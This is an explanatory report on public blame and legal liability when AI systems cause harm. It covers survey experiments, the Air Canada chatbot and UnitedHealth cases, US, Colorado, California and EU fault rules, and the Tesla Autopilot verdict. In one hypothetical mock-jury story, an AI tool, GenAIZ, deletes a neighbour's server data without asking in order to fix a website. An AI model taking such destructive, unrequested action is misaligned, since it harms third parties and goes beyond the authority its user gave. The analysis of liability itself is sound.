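In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested part of Danaher's argument using Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

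In Kneer and Christen's story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and its pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, and how far the pilot and the general were responsible for the deaths. The researchers asked about causal and moral responsibility separately so that participants would not confuse the two.

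Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whoever the pilot was. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, but their average rating for it was above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he had sent EMEX2. The table gives both differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied.

| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human one | How much more responsible the general was with an AI pilot |
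|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The pattern was the same in all three countries. The gap between the pilots looks about twice as large in Germany as in the United States, but the test for a difference between countries just missed significance (p = 0.088). In Japan, the AI's average was not clearly above or below the midpoint. Japanese participants held the general responsible whichever pilot he sent, while Americans and Germans clearly did so only when he sent the AI.

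When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the human team and the mixed one. They take this as a sign that people strongly want to hold somebody responsible. If participants had agreed with Sparrow that nobody is responsible, the mixed team's average should have been close to the bottom of the scale.

But participants may have thought that a general deserves more blame for sending a machine to make lethal decisions than for sending an experienced pilot. That would be a sensible judgment about the general's own choice, and it would produce the same ratings even if participants weren't looking for someone to blame in place of the pilot.

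Kneer and Christen's results for the general show the opposite of one statement in their paper, that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. Participants did hold him less responsible for the AI's crime than they held Woods for his own, but Woods had dropped the bomb himself.

The study supports Danaher's claim that people will look for someone to hold responsible when a machine does harm. It does not directly test whether they want retribution, because participants were not asked about punishment. It also cannot test his forecast that robots will cause more harm, or his claim that neither robots nor their makers are fitting targets for retribution, because that claim is about what they deserve. Participants could not blame EMEX2's manufacturer or programmers, and Danaher was mainly concerned with everyday robots, not weapons.

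### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked about punishment in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 US residents, who each read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either under supervision or completely autonomously. Participants rated the agent on four-point scales, which seem to have run from 0 to 3.

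| Average rating | Human | AI program or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| Deserves punishment | 2.41 | 1.42 |
| Aware of its actions | 1.92 | 0.54 |

Participants wanted to punish the machines a fair amount, though much less than the humans, and thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. On average, they did not believe punishment would achieve retribution or deter the machines from future offences. They also opposed letting machines own assets or have physical independence, which Lima and colleagues treat as preconditions for making them pay compensation or punishing them as criminals. A smaller, demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

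Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish AI even though they believe punishment would not work. This conflict appears in the averages but is less clear within individuals. Participants who had more faith in deterrence or retribution also wanted more punishment (correlations of 0.34 and 0.28), and a significant number wanted none at all. Some of the apparent contradiction may therefore come from averaging the answers of people who disagree.

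Participants thought that an AI could learn from its wrongful actions, so Lima and colleagues suggest that people may mainly want punishment to reform the AI. But participants who believed an AI could reform were no keener on punishment than those who did not (a correlation of −0.02), which is evidence against this suggestion.

People may also punish on impulse. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reports that participants would give up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's share, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

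Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to an AI harm leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by punishing someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. If she is right, punishing the developer may not be enough. But the anger at bankers in 2008 suggests that people care most about seeing humans punished. Lima and colleagues found that participants wanted to punish both the AI and the people and companies connected with it, but did not test whether punishing one would reduce the wish to punish the other.

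### Blaming the computer as a mistake

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth is a useful test of the main views on whether blaming a machine makes sense. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes the case, which families of dead patients brought in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, systematically denied patients necessary, physician-approved care after they left hospital. They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept using it, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still going on in April 2026.

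The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in the 1990s that blaming software is a mistake that shelters the people behind it. Computers were taking over tasks from people in positions of responsibility, so they became an obvious target for blame when a task went wrong. Once people had one explanation for an error, they tended to underestimate the part humans had played.

An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) discusses an outcry in the UK over an algorithm accused of getting students' results wrong, although it had almost certainly worked as specified. The people who had specified it kept their positions while everyone blamed the "AI". In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr extends the argument to describing AI in human terms, such as "hallucinating", and argues that the more we humanise these systems, the easier it is for their creators to dodge responsibility.

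This view combines the claim that machines cannot be blameworthy with the claim that blaming them protects their makers. Most philosophers accept the first, though Christian List's *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) treats AI systems as possible moral agents. The experimental evidence for the second is weak, because participants who blame an AI more do not reliably blame the company less. But if Nissenbaum is right that people stop looking once they have found one explanation, asking participants about the company may hide the effect by prompting them to consider its role.

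The UnitedHealth case does not fit the scapegoat argument well. The families' complaint about the algorithm is part of their case against the company, which they say knew about the errors. UnitedHealth says that human reviewers made the decisions, rather than blaming the algorithm. If those reviewers did little more than confirm nH Predict's output, they could become a moral crumple zone. The scapegoat argument is still a useful warning, because someone who concludes only that the algorithm was faulty has not asked who chose to keep using it.

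### What blame can still do

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They ask what blame is for and whether it can still do those things when its target is a machine. Their main example is a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. They consider six functions of blame:

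- **Retribution.** Blame probably cannot harm the car, so it cannot give the car what it deserves. Altehenger and Menges do not mind, because they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer.
- **Changing behaviour.** This could work if the car learned from blame, or if complaints led a human to reprogram it.
- **Conversation.** Pedestrians may be unable to reason with the car, but they can discuss with each other what was wrong with its behaviour, as people today discuss slaveholders who are long dead.
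- **Protest.** Blaming the car puts on record that it is unacceptable to endanger pedestrians.
- **Signalling.** People who blame the car show others which norms they care about and that they are on the victims' side.
- **Managing relationships.** People can stop relying on a car that has failed them, much as donors might give less to a charity that misused their money.

Blaming someone who is not blameworthy is normally unfair because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges think this objection does not apply to a self-driving car if blame cannot hurt it.

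Their argument depends on a broad idea of blame, which can include anger, protest and merely withdrawing trust. If blame is a judgment that an agent is at fault, as it is in Malle and colleagues' theory, that judgment is not true just because blaming the car is useful. People can also stop relying on a car without thinking it is at fault, as they would with a faulty lift.

Most of these functions don't require blaming the machine either. Pedestrians can protest just as well against the company that gave the car its priorities. The comparison with slaveholders has a similar weakness. We can learn from discussing slaveholders partly because they were people who should have known better, whereas discussing the car's priorities mostly teaches us about its designers.

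Goetze calls blame without a responsible subject "shouting into the void" and thinks it can offer no more than emotional catharsis. Ungless and colleagues reply that catharsis matters to victims, and that publicly condemning an AI could also set standards for the people who build the next one. The second point is plausible, but condemning the builders would set the same standards more directly.

Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine could let the real culprit off too easily, and that this is sometimes a good reason to blame only the company. But they point out that sometimes there is no other culprit, and that sometimes a victim needs support at once and the culprit is not there to blame.

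In the UnitedHealth case, relatives who call the algorithm cruel are protesting and showing solidarity with other patients. But the company can answer them, so even on Altehenger and Menges's account it may be better to blame only the company. Their argument is much stronger for Kiener's hypothetical car crash, in which neither Carol nor Dan was at fault, because blaming the car would not shield anyone from blame. However, people outside a company can rarely tell whether anyone inside it was at fault.

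### Public blame as evidence

Killoran and Park agree that AI systems cannot be responsible, but they think it is wasteful to dismiss public blame as irrational. They compare this blame to telemetry, the data engineers collect from a running system to find out what is going wrong. They distinguish three kinds of complaint, which point to different failures. The last column of the table applies them to UnitedHealth.

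| Complaint | Example | What may have failed | What to ask about UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | Transparency or explanation | Could patients find out why they had lost their care? |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | Human oversight | How often did reviewers overrule nH Predict? |
| Condemnation | "the AI is unethical" | The norms that govern the system and its use | Did managers know about the errors and accept them? |

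The question about overruling the tool is especially useful because it would test UnitedHealth's defence that nH Predict was only a guide. That defence would be hard to believe if reviewers almost never departed from the tool, even when a patient's physician disagreed with it.

Killoran and Park wrote an opinion piece and did not test whether each kind of complaint points to the failure they match it with. People may say they don't understand a system because its makers explained it badly, or because they themselves never read the explanation. Blame also depends on things unrelated to the failure. For example, Joo's participants blamed an AI more because it had a name and a favourite film.

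A lack of complaints is even harder to interpret. If fewer than 1% of UnitedHealth's patients really did appeal, an insurer that relied on complaints could have missed almost all of its mistakes. Complaints can help locate problems, but they are a poor measure of how often a system fails.

This approach is compatible with most of the scapegoat argument. An investigator can take a complaint about an algorithm seriously without accepting that the algorithm is the culprit. Killoran and Park object that accepting the scapegoat argument means dismissing what public blame can reveal about a failure, and that the argument gives institutions little guidance on responding to public anger.

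### What surveys can and cannot settle

Surveys alone cannot establish who deserves blame, because a majority can be wrong about that, as it can about medicine. Whether EMEX2 deserves blame depends on what it can understand and control, and on what blame requires. People in three countries rated it above the midpoint, but their ratings don't change any of these things.

People's ratings also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Danaher cites experiments in which participants held a robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing or if it looked less human, though neither is evidence of whether the robot could be culpable.

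Surveys also leave out much of the work of finding out what happened. Kneer and Christen could tell participants that EMEX2 made its own decisions, but someone would have to investigate what UnitedHealth's reviewers did. A poll in which everyone blamed the company would not show whether the reviewers had made the decisions.

Surveys can, however, refute claims about what people think or will accept. Sparrow wrote that we "typically baulk" at the idea that robots could be morally responsible, but Kneer and Christen's participants mostly did not baulk at it. Anyone who proposes that society should treat some AI harms as nobody's fault also has to consider how many people may still want someone punished.

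These attitudes could change. Lima and colleagues cite critics of the retribution gap who think people can learn to control their wish for retribution. Kneer and Christen worry that people could then stop wanting to punish even those who deserve it. Danaher's fear that people will lose trust in the law is harder to assess because it depends on how they react when a court punishes nobody, which neither study measured.

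## How the law divides fault when the AI cannot be a defendant

People cannot sue an AI system, however much they want to blame or punish it, because it is not a legal person. When an AI system contributes to a harm, a court must assign the fault to people, companies or public bodies, or leave the victim to bear the loss.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada came close to arguing that a chatbot could be responsible for its own error. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which was that the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver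 to Toronto and back at full price, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

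Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, so Moffatt bore none of the fault.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It never explained why it should not be liable for what its representatives told customers, or what kind of chatbot it was using. The legal reasoning was also quite ordinary. Rivers found the airline itself negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada was the only defendant, so Rivers did not have to divide the fault.

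### One loss under different rules

Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the company that deployed the AI and 60% to the user. In the United States, how much the victim receives depends on the state's rules.

Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the damages by the victim's share of the fault, so the victim can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Many states compromise by barring recovery only if the victim's share reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%.

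Other rules determine how much each defendant owes. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, defendants pay only for their own shares, so the deployer owes $30,000 and the user $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $90,000 from either of them. A deployer that pays it all can usually try to recover $60,000 from the user, but it loses that money if the user can't pay. Some states compromise here too, for example by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault.

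| Rules | Victim can collect if both defendants can pay | Victim can collect if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence, either form of liability | $0 | $0 |

Vicarious liability can make a company pay even if its managers took every care, because it makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. If the deployer's 30% of the fault came entirely from one technician's mistake, the deployer would still owe the $30,000. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

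Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A careful company could therefore owe all of a $100,000 loss caused by its defective AI system, even though a jury asked about negligence would have found the company 0% at fault. Justice Traynor gave the classic justification in a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that a manufacturer can insure itself against injuries and spread the cost among the public, which an injured person cannot do.

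### Four stories for a mock jury

American verdict forms do not list the AI as a party, so researchers cannot tell from real verdicts whether jurors would have blamed it, or whom they blamed in its place. Nguyen and colleagues therefore asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in an online experiment. They first taught the participants that an act counts as legal fault only if a reasonably careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

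Each participant judged two of four stories, which produced 398 records. In every story, the victim lost $100,000, nobody involved in the lawsuit meant any harm, and a company called Z Inc. had developed and deployed the AI system, GenAIZ.

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan used GenAIZ and several older programs to make recordings in which an influencer seemed to cry that she had been kidnapped. He shared them on a forum. A scammer played one of them to her husband, who sent the money without calling her. The police could not tell which program had made that recording.
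- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition followed a diet from GenAIZ, which his friend had requested for him, along with the friend's own advice to fast once a week. He ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor first. The fasting damaged his kidneys, but the diet was safe.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ to get feedback. Z Inc. trained the system on users' uploads unless they opted out, and other users were able to retrieve long excerpts. The author lost his book deal.
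- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked GenAIZ to fix his slow website, which was on a server he shared with a neighbour's online shop. GenAIZ deleted the neighbour's data to free up space, without asking. The neighbour managed the server and had ignored advice to label his files and back them up.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned rules for converting fault into payments and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

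In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. (This figure and those below exclude records in which participants failed a check on the facts.) Participants gave the AI some fault in 25% of individual judgments. That share was 40% for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, but only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan, where the AI had not clearly contributed to the harm.

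Some participants treated the AI as independent of the company. One gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame Z Inc. separately. Another gave the AI only 20% for reproducing the manuscript because it was up to the deployer to teach the system better.

### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know who would take on the AI's fault in the second phase. If the deployer should be responsible for its AI, as an employer is for an employee, the deployer should take on all of that fault. They call any part that moves to the user or the victim "blame leakage".

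In the first phase, three participants divided the blame for the leaked manuscript identically: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Moving the AI's 15 points to the deployer would raise the deployer's share to 55% and leave the others unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues call this the absolute reference. One of the three participants later gave exactly this answer.

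But a participant could also have kept the three remaining parties' shares of fault in the same proportion. Those shares totaled 85% in the first phase, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100%. This is the proportional reference, and the second participant's answer matched it after rounding.

The third participant did neither, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. The last column of the table shows how this could divide a $100,000 loss under comparative negligence and several liability.

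| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim can collect (and if the user has no money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Absolute reference | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 ($55,000) |
| Proportional reference | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – | $88,200 ($47,100) |
| Third participant's answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 ($30,000) |

The deployer's share was 25 points lower than under the absolute reference, with 15 of those points going to the victim and 10 to the user. It was 17 points lower than under the proportional reference, with about 13 going to the victim and 4 to the user. The deployer's share was also smaller than when the AI was still on the list.

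Answers like this third one were fairly unusual. Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 records. By the absolute standard, the deployer did not take on all of the AI's fault in 71 of them (73%). The rest leaked to the user alone in 31 records, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional standard, fault leaked in only 26 of 95 records (27%). This standard excludes two records where the AI had received all the fault.

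Which standard is better depends on the purpose. The proportional standard is fairer for testing whether people change their minds about the deployer, since someone who only scales up three numbers has not changed their opinion of anyone. American courts often scale up the remaining shares in the same way when a defendant cannot pay. In one California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80%. But if the deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does, scaling up still costs the victim money, and the absolute standard measures that loss.

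Both percentages overstate the case for leakage as a general tendency. In the 26 records without absolute leakage, participants moved all or nearly all of the AI's fault to the deployer. That is more than the deployer's proportional share, unless the deployer already had almost all the human fault. So by the proportional standard, participants may have moved extra fault towards the deployer about as often as away from it.

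About 25 of the 97 records also came from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. A participant who moved the AI's fault to the user in those stories was arguably correcting a mistake. Every participant lost the option of blaming the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have changed if they had divided the fault a second time with that option still available.

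### Predicting who gets more fault

Nguyen and colleagues also used the experiment to test the Path Model of Blame. They used each participant's yes-or-no answers to rank the victim, deployer and user. Parties that had not caused the harm ranked lowest. Parties that had caused it unintentionally ranked above them, and higher still if they had a duty to prevent it, were able to prevent it, or both. A party that had caused it on purpose would have ranked highest.

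The model predicted the order of the shares well. Among pairs of parties that had both caused the harm unintentionally, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault 84% of the time in the second phase, compared with 58% if the same shares had been assigned at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. The yes-or-no answers can therefore indicate who will get more fault, but they do not reliably predict how a jury will divide $100,000.

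Seeing AI as humanlike made little difference to how much fault participants gave GenAIZ. That fault had a correlation of 0.12 with how capable of planning and self-control they thought AI was, and 0.11 with how capable they thought it was of feeling pleasure and pain. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero. However, Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems participants used in daily life, not about GenAIZ, and two-thirds of participants rated AI at zero on both questions about feeling. This leaves open whether a more humanlike GenAIZ would have received more fault, as the AI did in Joo's experiments.

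### When one percentage point is worth $51,000

Rules that deny compensation at a set share of fault may tempt jurors to adjust the facts. If victims with 50% of the fault recover nothing, a juror who feels sorry for a victim who lost $100,000 can find 49% instead, which lets the victim recover $51,000. When jurors deliberately avoid applying a law in this way, lawyers call it jury nullification.

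In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants one of four threshold rules: contributory negligence, a 50% bar on recovery, joint and several liability for any defendant with at least 1% of the fault, or joint and several liability only for defendants with at least 51%. The comparison group learned only rules without a threshold.

Participants crossed a threshold in only 10 of 258 records (3.9%) after learning a threshold rule, and in 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, which was just significant (p = 0.036).

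None of the participants who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, assuming that Z Inc. had led the editor to believe the file would be safe, though nothing in the story supported this. Another lowered the victim's share for the data loss from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. A third had blamed only the user for the fake kidnapping, but then gave 10% each to the victim and the deployer. Under joint and several liability, this raised what Z Inc. could have to pay from nothing to $90,000.

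The experiment was a fairly weak test of contributory negligence, because only 23% of the relevant records started with the victim at 1 to 20% fault, the range in which Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors to be tempted to adjust the victim's share. Real jurors also see the victim, hear from lawyers and deliberate together. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so would bar compensation. Because that study compared different states, it can't prove that the rule caused the difference, but it suggests that real juries may respond to thresholds more than these participants did.

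### A proposal for joint and several liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose that American states apply joint and several liability when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause a single harm. In Nevada and Oregon, each defendant normally pays only its own share, but both states already make a similar exception for toxic spills.

The proposal would help when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay. In the manuscript example, under the third participant's verdict, it would let the author collect $75,000 from Z Inc. instead of $30,000. It would not restore the $15,000 that the author lost because his share of the fault rose from 10% to 25%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would not help victims when fault shifts only to them. It also would not help if jurors found the deployer free of fault.

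They take the rarity of threshold crossings as a sign that jurors would not invent fault to make a rich company pay. This is encouraging, but under joint and several liability, any invented fault would be very expensive for the company. In the kidnapping example, several liability would have cost Z Inc. $10,000, a ninth of what it could owe under the proposed rule.

### California and Colorado

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section comes from a bill, AB 316, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet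 as opponents.

Companies can still dispute that their AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and offer evidence that other people were at fault. In Kiener's car crash example, Carol's company could not blame the car, but it could show that no competent test would have revealed the anomaly. The section also does not specify who takes the AI's share of the fault. A Californian juror who would have given the AI 15% could still assign that 15% to the user or the victim.

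Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, is more specific about who can share the fault. It covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. If someone sues for unlawful discrimination over such a decision, the court must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Suppose a hiring tool illegally screens out an applicant, who loses $100,000. If the employer is 60% at fault and the developer 40%, they owe $60,000 and $40,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, but it leaves in place any that already exists.

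A developer is liable under this rule only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. An employer that screened applicants with software sold for an unrelated purpose could not pass any of the fault on to the developer. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own part in the discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between developer and deployer largely to contracts, reasoning that both are probably corporations able to negotiate. Colorado's lawmakers evidently did not want to rely on contracts in discrimination cases.

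The act gives no new reason to put fault on the person who suffered the discrimination, and the division of fault it requires does not include an individual employee who ran the tool. This leaves much less room in these cases to shift fault to users and victims.

The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for it in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override the act.

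### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them.

The directive treats fault shifted to a user differently from fault shifted to the victim. If a user's mistake and the defect both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, though it may be able to recover some of it from the user. If the victim was at fault, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. On a $100,000 loss, shifting 10 percentage points of fault from the AI to the victim could therefore cost the victim $10,000, while shifting them to the user would cost the victim nothing.

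But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work. None of the four victims in the mock jury experiment would clearly benefit. The couple in the kidnapping story and the author lost only money, the neighbour's files were business records, and the diet that GenAIZ suggested was safe. The directive is also aimed at whoever makes or supplies the product, so it would usually not cover a company that only uses another firm's AI to serve its customers, as many deployers do.

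A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. Carol's company might succeed with this defence, so strict liability does not guarantee that someone will pay for a harm nobody could have prevented.

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The original text applied to products placed on the market after that date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the cutoff to 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, so courts will probably take years to settle when an answer makes an AI defective.

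### A driver, a car and $243 million

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). He had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on and was looking for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

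In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla therefore owed more than $242 million, which shows that a party with a third of the fault can owe more than the victims lost.

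Tesla's share was about twice the average that Avery's participants gave the company behind an AI, perhaps because this jury heard evidence that Tesla's design was defective, while Avery described a well-tested AI. The law school's article suggests that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. But one verdict is weak evidence, and Tesla did persuade this jury to give McGee most of the fault.

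The victims argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads of this kind, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written by the Chamber and other industry groups in support of Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the brief argues that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash.

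A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The rules could also change in the meantime, since Electrek reports that a lobbying firm has begun working for Tesla in Florida on liability for driver-assistance systems.

### Against making the deployer take all of the AI's fault

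Nguyen and colleagues use as a benchmark the rule that the deployer absorbs all of the AI's fault, but they do not commit to it. They mention two arguments for the rule, one treating the AI as the deployer's employee and the other treating it as a product, and both have difficulties.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence, but an AI cannot be negligent in law, so strictly speaking there is no negligence to attribute to an employer. To apply the doctrine, a court would first have to decide what a reasonable AI system would have done and who counted as its employer. In the data loss story, the restaurant owner gave GenAIZ the password and told it what to do, so he resembles its employer at least as much as Z Inc. does.

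The product argument works only if the product was defective. Mock jurors sometimes blamed GenAIZ for the kidney damage, even though the victim's doctor had testified that its diet plan was safe. If Z Inc., the deployer, had to pay for whatever share of fault jurors assigned to the AI, it would be paying for harm that its product did not cause.

Critics could add that users and victims would take less care if the deployer paid for the AI's mistakes. The restaurant owner could have told GenAIZ that the server held someone else's data, and the neighbour could have backed up that data. This worry is easy to exaggerate, because the deployer would take on only the AI's share of the fault. In the manuscript example, the editor would still answer for 35% and the author for 10%. The deployer can also often prevent the harm more easily than users or victims can. For example, Z Inc. could have made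 GenAIZ ask for permission before deleting files.

A more serious difficulty is that the deployer may not control how the AI behaves. A small shop that adds a chatbot to its website cannot retrain the model behind it. The experiment did not cover this problem because Z Inc. built its own system. If the law assigned all the AI's fault to the shop, the company that trained the model might pay nothing. Colorado's division by relative fault handles this better, at least in discrimination cases, if someone can find out which company caused the failure.

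Industry groups mostly object to the cost. The Chamber of Commerce argues that large verdicts make manufacturers the insurers of reckless customers, and that companies will respond by leaving out new safety features. It also warns that some of the features the victims wanted carry risks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and cause a crash behind it. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay, and it offers little evidence of how much liability deters them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their milder proposal could also slow down small AI companies, but they think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it, though they estimate neither effect.

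These objections are stronger against a blanket rule than against making deployers pay in particular cases. In the manuscript story, Z Inc. chose to train its system on users' files by default when it could have asked for their consent, so there is a good argument for adding the AI's share of the fault to the company's. In the kidnapping story, nobody could show that GenAIZ had made the recording the scammer used, and any fault a juror assigned to the AI should probably have gone to the fan who shared the recordings.

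## Designing systems and organisations so that blame reaches those responsible

Courts divide fault after a harm, using whatever evidence they can get. Developers and deployers decide much earlier what evidence will exist, who can stop a mistake, and whose name a victim sees on the screen. They can use these choices to clarify the facts or to protect themselves.

### What the measures should achieve

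People who had a duty to prevent a harm and could have done so should have to answer for it, and nobody else should have to answer in their place. This aim differs from making people blame companies more or AI less. A company that took every reasonable precaution should get less blame than one that ignored its own test results.

Porter and colleagues use the term role-responsibility for the duties that come with a job or position. They argue that a person can be accountable only if they had such a duty, but that having it is not enough. Punishing people only because they held a certain role, or were closest to the harm, is a form of scapegoating.

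One way to judge a measure is to imagine two versions of the same accident, where the company ignored a warning in only one. A good measure would make people blame the company more when it had ignored the warning. Most relevant experiments are less informative because they record only whether blame or trust went up or down.

### Naming the company and its role

An AI product could state which company built the model, which company put it into service and who handles complaints. An incident report could add what each of them did. These details would help people who would otherwise think only of the chatbot.

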